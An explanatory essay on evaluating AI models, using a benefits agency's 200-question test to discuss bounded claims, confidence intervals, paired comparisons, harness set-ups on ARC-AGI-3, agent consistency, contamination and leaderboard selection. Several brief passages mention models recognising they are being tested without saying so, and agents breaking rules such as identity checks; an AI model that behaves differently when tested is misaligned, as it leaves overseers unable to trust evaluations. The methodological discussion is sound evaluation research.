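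One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, but showing that it cannot would require trying every combination of prompt, tools and computing time, which is impossible. Repeating one prompt helps only a little. After the 500 failed requests for a laboratory procedure in the earlier example, the model's true success rate with that prompt could still be as high as about 0.6% (at 95% confidence, if the attempts were independent), so someone who tried a thousand times might succeed about six times. *Measuring what Matters* describes one study in which repeated trials showed that models could do certain tasks, though they rarely gave a successful answer.

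Negative claims also go out of date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do, including solving maths and science problems that need new insight. By the autumn, newer AI systems had proved long-standing mathematical conjectures. The list may have been right about the models of its time, but a claim about what "AI" cannot do holds only until somebody builds a model that can do it. A claim about one named model can also become false if someone gives that model better tools. *Safety Cases* (2024), which discusses how developers could argue that a system is safe, therefore calls for a large margin of safety when the argument is that the system lacks a dangerous ability. A model that fails even much easier versions of a dangerous task provides more reassurance than one that narrowly fails the task itself.

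This asymmetry matters most to people who need to know whether a system could ever do something. The benefits agency instead wants to know how often a model will answer correctly. It would learn almost nothing from one excellent letter, and failures are as informative to it as successes.

### What the agency's 200 questions support

Suppose the agency's questions cover the common benefits well but include no appeals or non-English letters. Its scores of 84% for model A and 80% for model B still hold for English questions about common benefits. The agency can also learn from the wrong answers, for instance if most of them involve the same rule.

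The agency can't conclude that model A would answer 84% of its letters correctly. If a quarter of the letters are appeals or in other languages, the test covers only the other three quarters. Even if the 200 questions represent those perfectly, model A's accuracy on all the letters could be anywhere from 63%, if it gets every untested letter wrong, to 88%, if it gets every one right. For model B, the range is 60% to 85%. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so the test doesn't show which model is better for all the agency's letters. Model B would be more accurate overall if it beat model A by more than 12 percentage points on the untested letters.

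Desai and colleagues' findings give some reason to expect the generally stronger model to stay ahead on appeals, though with only four points between the two, it isn't clear which one is stronger. The findings give no reason to expect 84% accuracy on appeals, because a test can rank models correctly and still be much easier than the real work. Appeals may well be harder, since the model has to understand why the office refused a claim and which deadline applies.

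Other languages are a greater worry. Bengio and colleagues cite an evaluation across 83 languages in which models did substantially worse in languages with non-Latin scripts and in those with little digital text. In another study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. The English score is therefore weak evidence of how well the models would handle letters in Amharic, and probably somewhat better evidence for letters in Spanish. The agency also can't conclude that the models are unable to handle these letters, because it never tested the models on them.

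The agency could write more test questions, ideally by drawing letters at random from each group in its own files. Or it could use the model only for the kind of letter it has tested and leave appeals and foreign-language letters to its clerks. Someone or something would then have to sort the letters, and a letter about a late payment may turn out in its last paragraph to be an appeal. If the model does the sorting, the agency has to test that ability too.

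### Settling for a bounded claim

Many evaluators would reply that full coverage is impossible and unnecessary. People can always think of another kind of letter, so a test of every kind would never be finished. On this view, an evaluator should say exactly what the test covered and claim nothing more.

This is a good answer for the agency, which can limit what it uses the model for. It also greatly weakens the complaint that nobody knows how to assess AI comprehensively, at least when the user has a definite job in mind. Burnell and colleagues propose a general list of faculties, but they stress that testing those faculties is no substitute for testing a system on the actual work it will do.

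But a bounded claim has to include its bounds. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises reviewers to expect researchers to name what they want to measure, explain how the benchmark relates to it, justify choosing that benchmark and set out its limitations. Wide use of a benchmark, the guidelines add, doesn't make it valid or suitable. Together with the review's advice on definitions and sampling, this suggests that a bounded claim should state:

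- the ability the evaluator set out to measure, and which parts of it the test leaves out;
- where the tasks came from, how the evaluator chose them, and why they are a fair sample of the work;
- which system took the test, with which tools, and when;
- the score on each part, as well as the total;
- for any claim that the system cannot do something, which prompts and tools the evaluator tried, and how many times.

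The agency might write: "In November 2026, model A, with access to the handbook, correctly answered 84% of 200 questions in English about common benefits. Our staff wrote the questions from the handbook. We did not test appeals or letters in other languages." It should also give the score for each benefit. A director could safely act on this statement, though it is less impressive than "84% accurate on benefits letters".

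*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) shows how to state a benchmark's bounds in numbers. It lists each occupation's score beside the share of that occupation's relevant work activities that the benchmark covers. One occupation has a score of 0.93 with 1 of 11 activities covered, and another has 0.89 with 4 of 13. The lower score is arguably more useful because it is evidence about more of the job, though the scores alone would give the opposite impression.

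A claim limited to the tested tasks is less useful to someone who has to rule out a danger. A government that wants to know whether a model could help make a weapon can't restrict the model's users to the prompts in the test, and the model may give dangerous help in response to prompts that weren't tested.

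## Getting a score that can be trusted and repeated

Even a carefully bounded claim depends on its score. If the agency tested model A on another 200 questions of the same kind, it probably wouldn't get exactly 84% again. The score could also change if the agency changed the set-up by rewording its questions, giving the model more time to reason or running it in different software. Evaluators have standard formulas for the effect of drawing different questions but nothing comparable for the effect of the set-up, and they often disagree about which set-up is right.

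### How large a gap chance can produce

The standard error of a score is roughly how far the score would typically move if the evaluator drew a new sample of questions. When every answer is either right or wrong, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. This gives √(0.84 × 0.16/200), or 2.6 percentage points, for model A and 2.8 points for model B. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, or from about 79% to 89% for model A and from about 74% to 86% for model B.

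The agency mainly cares about the gap between the two scores. If it treats them as coming from independent samples, it can square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root, which gives a standard error of 3.8 points for the gap. The gap is 4 points, plus or minus about 7.5, so model A could be anywhere from 3.5 points worse than model B to 11.5 points better. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time.

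The uncertainty is even greater if the agency follows the Network's advice and holds back some questions for the final result. With 50 questions, the same gap would be 4 points, plus or minus 15 points.

The agency can also work out how many questions it needs. Suppose the models' true accuracies are 84% and 80%, and the agency wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (a power of 80%). The number of questions per model is about

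(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.04² ≈ 1,440.

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level. The first 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and its resemblance to model A's score is a coincidence. With only 200 questions, the agency had less than a one in five chance of detecting a real four-point difference. Halving the difference to be detected multiplies the number of questions needed by about four.

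### Comparing the models question by question

Both models answered the same 200 questions, some of which are hard for any model, but this calculation treats each model as if it had answered its own set. The agency can make use of the overlap by comparing the models question by question, which statisticians call a paired analysis. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't separate them, so the result depends on the questions that only one model gets right.

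Model A got 32 questions wrong and model B got 40. If 30 of those were the same questions, model A alone was right on 10 and model B alone was right on 2. The standard error of the gap between their scores is √((s − d²)/n), where s is the share of questions that only one model got right, d is the gap and n is the number of questions. The gap here is 4 points, with a 95% margin of error of 3.3 points, so chance alone would rarely produce it. If the models had missed only 20 of the same questions, the agency's director would still see scores of 84% and 80%, but model A alone would be right on 20 questions and model B alone on 12. The margin of error would then be 5.5 points, and chance could easily produce the gap.

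Pairing can also greatly reduce the number of questions the agency needs. To detect a true four-point gap with 80% power, it would need about 290 questions if exactly one model was right on 6% of them, as in the 10-to-2 split, and about 780 if that share was 16%. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, the share would be about 30% and pairing would not reduce the number of questions. But models often miss the same questions, and pairing uses data the agency already has. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the question-level differences and their standard errors alongside the scores when comparing models.

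The agency's evidence would also be weaker if its 200 questions consisted of five about each of 40 letters. A model that misreads a letter may get all five wrong, so the five answers contain less information than answers about five different letters. With n questions in total, m per letter, and a correlation of ρ between answers about the same letter, the effective number of questions is n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). If ρ is 0.3, this is 200/2.2, or about 91. Using 91 instead of 200 in the independent-samples calculation gives a gap of 4 points plus or minus 11.

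Asking more questions about the same letters wouldn't help much. Ten questions about each of the 40 letters would raise the effective number of questions from 91 to only 108, while five questions about each of 80 letters would raise it to 182. Finding more letters would probably be worth the extra effort.

Repeated runs create a similar problem. If the agency asks each question five times, it has 1,000 answers but still only 200 questions. If it then puts n = 1,000 into the simple formula, the standard error will be much too small. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, reports that the correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones when evaluators sample the same questions repeatedly.

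### These questions or all questions like them

Suppose each model gives the same answer every time it is asked the same question. Model A's accuracy on the agency's 200 questions is then exactly 84%, and the agency can be certain that model A did better than model B on those questions, but it still doesn't know which model would do better on the next 200.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), published in February 2026 as NIST report AI 800-3, names these two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider set of similar questions that the test represents. Evaluators often report a single percentage without specifying which they mean, although the two have different uncertainty. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, two models can differ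 significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) suits generalized accuracy, which is what the agency wants. For benchmark accuracy it gives intervals that are too wide, because it includes variation from sampling the questions, which the evaluator treats as fixed.

Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty that comes from randomness in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. If randomness accounts for a third of the variance in model A's results, asking every question five times would reduce the standard error from 2.6 points to 2.2, and no number of repeats would reduce it below 2.1. An agency with money for 1,000 answers would learn more about generalized accuracy from 1,000 different questions, if it could write them, than from repeating fewer questions.

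Keller and colleagues also propose using generalized linear mixed models, which have long been used in other fields but by few AI evaluators. With this method, an evaluator uses all the results together to estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty, rather than simply averaging the answers. The NIST team tried this on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the method gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from ordinary averaging, but with narrower confidence intervals. However, it requires more assumptions about the data, and an evaluator can check only some of them.

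It can also reveal something about the test. The question writers' difficulty labels in GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how difficult AI models found the questions. In another benchmark, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. The models were more consistent when they repeated a table problem, but their performance varied more from one table problem to another. To improve on 83%, someone might therefore look for the particular table problems that models fail, while for the arguments it might help to ask several times and take the most common answer.

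With only two models and 200 questions, the agency probably has too little data to gain much from a mixed model. No statistical method can make its questions more representative. Generalized accuracy means accuracy on a wider set of questions similar to those in the test. If staff wrote all the test questions from the handbook, that wider set consists of handbook-style questions, and the interval of 79% to 89% doesn't allow for the difference between those and real letters.

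### One model, two scores

The set-up can change a score by much more than chance does. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with an adapted set-up and 70.3% with the standard one, according to November 2026 results from the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The benchmark consists of abstract, turn-based games without instructions, so an AI agent has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people can solve all of the games. The score also depends on how efficiently an agent plays compared with people.

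ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the same effect in more detail for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize tested in September. In the standard set-up, the model carries only the notes it writes from one request to the next. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran both set-ups at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

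| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort makes an enormous difference in the standard set-up but hardly matters in the adapted one. An evaluator who had tried only the adapted set-up might have wrongly concluded that computing budget has little effect on these games in general. The effects of different settings can depend on each other, so varying one at a time and adding up the results may not predict their combined effect. The adapted runs cost less at every level of effort, so their higher score did not come from spending more.

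OpenAI had found the same weakness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

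Results from the two set-ups are easy to mix up. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column of its results table. The lower figure comes from the standard set-up, while GPT-6 Astra came close to 100% only with the adapted one. Someone reading down the column would see a 92-point improvement in two months. With the standard set-up for both models, the improvement was about 55 points. That is still very large, but more than a third of the apparent gain came from changing the software. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for relying on the higher score, though it adds that ARC Prize published both figures on the day the model came out.

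The set-up may even change which model ranks first. The table gives scores of 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But in an earlier post, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz gives scores on the standard set-up of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Equal conditions or best performance

ARC Prize now reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard set-up shows how models compare when they all have the same minimal software. The adapted one shows how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it.

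There are good arguments for each set-up. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. It defended the standard set-up as a way to keep comparisons fair when it replied to OpenAI's July experiment (covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). OpenAI responds that its customers don't use the model that way. ChatGPT keeps the reasoning and compresses the history, and OpenAI trains its models to work like this. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its argument is strong if the aim is to predict how its products will perform.

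Evaluators who test models under identical conditions still have to check whether those conditions favour one of them. The same software may suit one model and handicap another, just as a handwritten exam is harder for someone who has always typed. The Decoder reports that part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked some features.

In a third set-up, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code, and the model built small programs to solve mazes and track moving guards. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools and does not compare them with the human scores.

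The agency would learn most from testing each model in the set-up it would buy. If its suppliers offer finished assistants, it should test those, even though their software differs. If it can only connect a model through one basic interface, a standardised comparison through that interface is more relevant than the highest score a developer has achieved. A government that has to rule out a danger needs to know each model's best performance, because a determined user would look for the set-up that works best.

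Evaluators who want to test models at their best must decide how much effort to put into elicitation. Too little can hide an ability, and tuning too closely to the test questions inflates the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record every change they tried, why they tried it and what effect it had. It also considers preregistration, or agreeing on the experiments before testing begins, best practice. For example, the agency could decide in advance to spend three days tuning each model. This would prevent it from tuning a favoured model until that model scored highest, though the same effort may not bring out every model's abilities equally well.

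### Different wordings and different theories

The wording of the questions is part of the set-up too. Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, such as deciding which of two words comes first in the alphabet or which of two statements is sarcastic. They compared each model's score on the original wording with its average over rephrased versions of the questions. The two differed by as much as 15 percentage points, and which was higher varied by model and by task. On questions about cause and effect, the smaller of two Qwen models scored higher than the larger one on the original wording but lower on the rephrased versions.

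These models had at most 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. When Jo and Wilson tested two much stronger models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the differences were generally smaller, up to about 8 points on one task and somewhat more on another. Those models are also old now. The experiment is good evidence that wording can change a score, but it doesn't show how much the score of a model released in late 2026 would change.

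Adding more questions won't necessarily solve this problem. Random errors tend to cancel out over a long test, but the same few people usually write all the questions in their own style. If the agency's staff always phrase questions like the handbook, a model that handles this phrasing well will have the same advantage on 2,000 questions as on 200. The confidence interval will narrow around a score that is too high. Rephrasing the questions in several ways would help more.

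Jo and Wilson also used the experiment to show that the same answers can support different conclusions, depending on the evaluator's theory of the ability. Most evaluators average the scores, which treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, instead estimates a model's ability in a way that accounts for each question's difficulty and how well it separates strong from weak test-takers. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks, but Jo and Wilson estimated its ability to be higher on one because that task's questions were harder. The two methods mostly ranked the models in the same order.

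The assumptions mattered more when Jo and Wilson tried to measure separate skills. They first assumed that recommending films required social reasoning, among other skills, so a model that recommended badly got a low score for social reasoning. When they reanalyzed the same answers assuming the task also required knowledge of the world, the estimates for social reasoning rose markedly, because a lack of knowledge could now explain some of the failures.

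None of these methods is correct for every purpose. The agency could reasonably use a plain average if the mix of questions roughly matches the mix in its post. If it wants to know whether model A fails at arithmetic or at reading, it needs a theory of which questions require which skill, and a mistake in that theory could lead it to look for the wrong remedy. Jo and Wilson therefore ask evaluators to state their assumptions and, where possible, to check whether the conclusion holds under different ones.

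### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Variation between runs may be the most important result for someone who will rely on an AI agent, even though an evaluator comparing averages can treat it as noise. The Princeton researchers who commented on NIST's draft studied this variation in more detail in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, ICML 2026). They ran 15 models on two benchmarks. One contains 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as looking up facts on the web and combining them. The other simulates airline customer service, where the agent has to change bookings and issue refunds. Each model attempted each task five times under the same conditions.

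One measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent with 70% accuracy has a consistency of 1 if it always fails on the same 30% of tasks, but only 0.16 if it has a 70% chance of success on every task.

Consistency was low for all 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action each time, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a problem in more ways. Rabanser and colleagues had set the models' randomness to zero wherever they could, so an evaluator can't assume this setting makes results repeatable. Small differences in how the provider's computers process a request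 can still change the outcome.

The researchers also tested whether agents could cope with disruption. Most handled faulty tools and changed data formats well, but many did noticeably worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Over the two years of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but a combined score for consistency, robustness to disruption and the ability to predict failure improved only slightly. Recent models did break rules far less often, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, and their confidence matched their success rate better than before.

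These results cover two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and a different scaffold might make the same models more consistent. ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the scaffold can matter. The customer-service results come from only 26 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. Some of the official answers were wrong, so an agent could lose marks for doing the job correctly. The finding that consistency is low across so many models is still fairly strong, but the exact size of any one model's improvement is much less certain.

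The way an evaluator combines repeated attempts can hide all of this. An agent with an independent 70% chance of success on each attempt has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and a 17% chance of succeeding all five times. A developer could truthfully advertise the 99.8%, which is the right figure for a programmer who can run five attempts and keep one that works. The 70% is more relevant to an agency that sends each letter once, and the 17% is more relevant to an agency that needs the same kind of letter to be right every time.

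### Questions a model has already seen

A score can also be too high because of contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the model's training data. Suppose 30 of the agency's questions had appeared on a public website with their answers, and model A had memorised them. It would have got those 30 right and 138 (81%) of the other 170. If model B had never seen any of the 30 and did equally well on both groups of questions, model A's real lead would be about one point. Running the test again wouldn't reveal the problem, because model A would give the same memorised answers each time.

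Contamination is a problem when a model has memorised the answers to the test questions and would fail new questions about the same benefits rules. Having the benefits handbook in the training data isn't contamination, because the agency wants a model that knows the rules.

An evaluator can avoid this by writing new questions and keeping them private, as the agency did. Shared benchmarks are harder to protect because someone has to hold the questions and run the tests for everyone else. NIST took on this role in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers can contribute data sets, and developers can submit models for NIST to test on data they have never had access to. NIST uses the same questions and scoring for every model.

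AITE starts with models that process images as well as text, in the areas of quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. It will expand in four phases and accept few outside models in the early ones. Participation is voluntary. NIST warns against assuming that results on the first, small collection of data sets predict performance in all real-world uses. So the programme addresses contamination well, but for now it would not help an agency that handles letters about benefits.

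Keeping test tasks secret also makes their errors harder to find. Outside researchers could find the errors in the airline tasks because the tasks were open to read. NIST is working with outside collaborators, which may help, but buyers will have to take more on trust with a blind test than with one they can inspect.

A model may recognise that it is taking a test even when the questions are private. If it does so on every run, repeating the test can produce a stable but misleading score. The agency can make recognition less likely by using letters that look like its real post, but it can't be sure that this has worked.

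### Which problems have a remedy

Evaluators know how to deal with chance. Every statistical routine in the *evalci* library is decades old, according to its makers. Yet *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding from the same year that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Few of the benchmark papers in the November 2025 review used any uncertainty estimates when comparing results. Carro and colleagues' phrase "lack of clarity" is a poor description of this part of the work, because the methods are clear but many evaluators don't use them.

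A buyer can easily measure how inconsistent an agent is by running it repeatedly, but making the agent more consistent is hard.

Contamination and the effects of wording have partial remedies. New, private questions protect well against contamination as long as they stay private. An outsider who can't inspect the training data may never be able to rule out contamination for an old public benchmark. Rephrasing each question shows whether a result depends on one wording, but nobody knows all the ways people would naturally ask it. The average score across rephrasings therefore still depends on which ones the evaluator chose.

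The choice of set-up depends partly on what the test is for. Once the agency knows it wants to predict how a finished assistant will handle its post, most of the argument between ARC Prize and OpenAI no longer affects it. A public leaderboard serves readers with different purposes, so no single set-up will suit them all, and publishing both scores with clear labels is probably the best available option. The two problems that still lack a good remedy are finding a model's true best performance and detecting when a model recognises a test without saying so in its written output. Larger samples don't solve either problem, and both matter most when a government or developer has to decide whether a model is dangerous.

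## How research habits decide what is measured

Habit may be one reason many evaluators still leave out error bars. Carro and colleagues base the second part of their claim, that existing practices shape what practitioners do, on a single 2022 study.

### What practitioners reported in 2022

Zhou and colleagues studied people who research, build, deploy or evaluate systems that generate text. They interviewed 18 people from 12 organisations about what their systems were for, what counted as good output and how they measured it. They then built a survey around the themes that came up, and 61 people completed it. Of these, 31 worked in academia, 17 in industry, 10 in both, and 3 in government or NGOs.

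When asked to rank what guides their evaluations, 55% put existing standards and practices among their top three considerations. Fewer chose the availability of data sets and metrics (36%) or maintaining performance in deployment (29%). Academics and non-academics often gave different answers:

| Survey answer | All | Academic | Non-academic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing standards and practices are a top-three consideration | 55% | 67% | 43% |
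| Availability of data sets and metrics is a top-three consideration | 36% | 45% | 26% |
| Performance in deployment is a top-three consideration | 29% | 12% | 46% |
| One goal of the evaluation is to report results in a paper | 77% | 90% | 63% |
| One goal is to report to a research community | 59% | 67% | 50% |
| Always or often use metrics developed for other tasks | 57% | 68% | 47% |
| Agree that such metrics can be reliably reused or adapted | 43% | 32% | 53% |

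Academics chose existing practice far more often than performance in deployment, while non-academics chose the two about equally often. The study therefore supports the 2025 claim well for researchers and less well for people who build products.

The last two rows are probably the best evidence of habit. A metric is a formula for scoring output. BLEU, for example, measures how many short sequences of words a machine translation shares with a human one, but one interviewee reported using it for language modelling in general. Of the academics, 68% regularly reused metrics from other tasks, but only 32% agreed that this was reliable. So at least a third regularly reused metrics in this way even though they did not agree it was reliable.

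More than half of all respondents (54%) thought it good practice to run as many automatic metrics as possible. One interviewee had come to use many because each had its own faults. Running many metrics, however, makes a lucky result more likely. If a useless change to a system has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement on any one metric, it has a 64% chance of doing so on at least one of 20 unrelated metrics. Real metrics overlap, so the actual chance would be lower.

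Automatic scores also influence which systems people get to judge. Among respondents who paid crowdworkers to rate output, 47% said they always or often did so only for systems that had scored well automatically (57% of academics, 36% of non-academics). This saves money, but the raters never see the systems they would have liked despite a poor score. If the benefits agency had used a multiple-choice quiz to narrow ten models down to two, it might have eliminated the model that wrote the best letters before any clerk read one.

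These numbers are rough. The 55% would have a margin of error of about 12 points even if the 61 respondents were a random sample, but Zhou and colleagues recruited them through their own contacts and social media and asked people to pass the invitation on. Most participants did research on English-language systems and lived in richer countries. The two groups had only about 30 people each, so the difference between 67% and 43% could be due to chance, but the difference between 12% and 46% on deployment probably isn't. The answers are also self-reported, and people may not notice their own habits or may prefer to call a convenient choice a "standard". The survey was done before today's chatbots and agents existed.

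### Which tests developers report at launch

More recent evidence comes from *SLR-Eval* (2026), which lists the 26 public coding benchmarks that six large developers reported in 39 model releases between October 2025 and October 2026. Terminal-Bench, in which an agent carries out tasks through a computer's command line, appears in 34 of the releases, including at least one from each developer. The five most popular benchmarks account for 59% of all mentions. Fourteen of the benchmarks appear in only one developer's releases.

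In 24 of the 26 tests, each task also states in advance what the software should do, and the grader checks whether the agent's output does it. None of them tests whether an agent can notice that the plan itself is bad, although deciding what to build is one of the hardest parts of software engineering. SWE-bench Verified, a popular test built from real bug reports and feature requests, excludes tasks with vague descriptions. *SLR-Eval* asked 23 agents to find and fix flaws in real design proposals, and the best agent scored 0.447 out of 1. The paper introduces its own benchmark, so its researchers had a reason to emphasise this gap, but it also publishes their classification of all 26 tests, which anyone can check.

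Other evidence shows that habits can change quickly. DeepSWE, a coding benchmark described in a 2026 paper, already appears in 18 releases across all six developers. Developers also have many alternatives. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Chao Wang, 2026) found 14,767 papers from January 2022 to August 2026 that introduced or updated tests for language models, with growing emphasis on action, interaction and professional work. Developers seem to replace individual benchmarks fairly easily but change the general form of the test more slowly.

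Launch counts can't show why a developer chose a test. All six developers may report Terminal-Bench because it is good, because customers ask for it or because their rivals report it. This makes it harder to treat popularity as evidence of quality. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selected some of its benchmarks because at least two of five release reports cited them, assuming that the developers had chosen them independently. If developers copy one another, a second citation adds little evidence that a benchmark is good.

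### Comparison with earlier results

Other systems already have published scores on an old benchmark, but not on a new one. A researcher who invents a better test has to run the competing systems on it, and readers still can't compare the results with last year's papers. So even a researcher who thinks the old test is poor has a reason to use it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* warns that wide use doesn't make a benchmark valid, but still advises researchers to report established metrics so that others can compare results.

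MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, shows how long this can keep a test in use. Desai and colleagues list 11 major releases from April 2025 to March 2026, at least eight of which included a score on MMLU or a variant of it. By then the test was losing its value for comparing the best models, several of which had scored above 90%. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), developers no longer report it for newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. This made comparison harder for developers further behind, because MMLU is one of the tests on which Indian models have their strongest reported results. Developers may also leave out a score because of the test's cost or because the score looks bad.

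The tests people inherit this way were not always chosen carefully. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 critical studies and describes how citation can turn a convenient choice into a standard. Developers often introduce a benchmark alongside a new model, and if the model becomes popular, others cite and reuse the benchmark. An older example is "Lena", a picture from a 1972 issue of Playboy that somebody happened to bring in. Image-processing researchers used it for decades.

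The review shows how such habits can form, but not how common they are. Eriksson and colleagues searched for papers that criticise benchmarks, starting from well-known critiques and following the citations, so they would not have found many papers by people satisfied with the benchmarks they use.

### Reviewers' expectations

The people who decide what gets published have a lot of influence over what is measured, since 77% of Zhou and colleagues' respondents wanted to report their results in a paper. One interviewee complained that reviewers cared only about how many benchmarks a model had been tested on, not whether it was more or less biased than others. When papers are judged this way, an author gains more from running another familiar benchmark than from measuring something reviewers didn't ask for. Only 20% of respondents systematically measured problems of fairness and inclusion other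 than toxic language (10% of academics, 30% of non-academics). Researchers who do study bias often publish that work in separate papers.

This pressure goes beyond text generation. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses the term "iron rule" for the convention of justifying a new machine learning method mainly by beating the best existing score. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues argue in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (2026) that this puts unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage, because they must immediately match methods that have had years of tuning. For instance, neural networks for translation existed in the 1990s, but statistical methods dominated until better computing power, data and training methods let neural systems win on the usual benchmarks.

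It isn't clear how much reviewers contributed to that delay. Neural translation may have worked badly on the computers of the time, in which case the benchmark results were right. Another of Lotfi and colleagues' examples partly counts against their argument. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that another can't tell from real ones, did not claim to outperform existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it and it became one of the most cited papers in the field.

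### Competition for rank

A high rank can bring customers and investors as well as citations. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark. They also point out that competition gives developers little reason to look for faults in their own results.

The most detailed evidence concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that opened in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The organisers then fit a statistical model to all the votes, in which the chance that model i beats model j depends on the difference between their scores:

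P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_j − s_i)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, ignoring ties.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published a score only for the version they released. In the three months before Meta released Llama 4, Meta tested 27 versions and Google tested 10. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs.

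Picking the best of many results raises a score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a supplier enters 27 versions of model B in the benefits agency's test, each with a true accuracy of 80% and each tested on a fresh set of 200 questions. Each score has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the best of the 27 is on average about two standard errors above the true accuracy. The supplier could expect to publish a score of nearly 86%, above model A's 84%.

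How much this matters on the real leaderboard is disputed. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this gap is within the margin of error. That is correct, but a company that publishes only its best result benefits from this kind of error. LMArena has the better argument about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives inconsistent figures, a gain of about 100 points from ten versions but about 50 points from 20, and both depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which corresponds to winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%. The advantage also shrinks as new votes come in.

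Private testing also selects for models that voters prefer, not just for lucky scores. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, both strong candidates on internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. A company that sees such a gap may well release the version that voters prefer. LMArena considers this an advantage, because it thinks a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That is true if visitors' votes reflect what other users need. The benefits agency needs correct deadlines, and a visitor who votes for the more pleasant of two answers may not have checked either.

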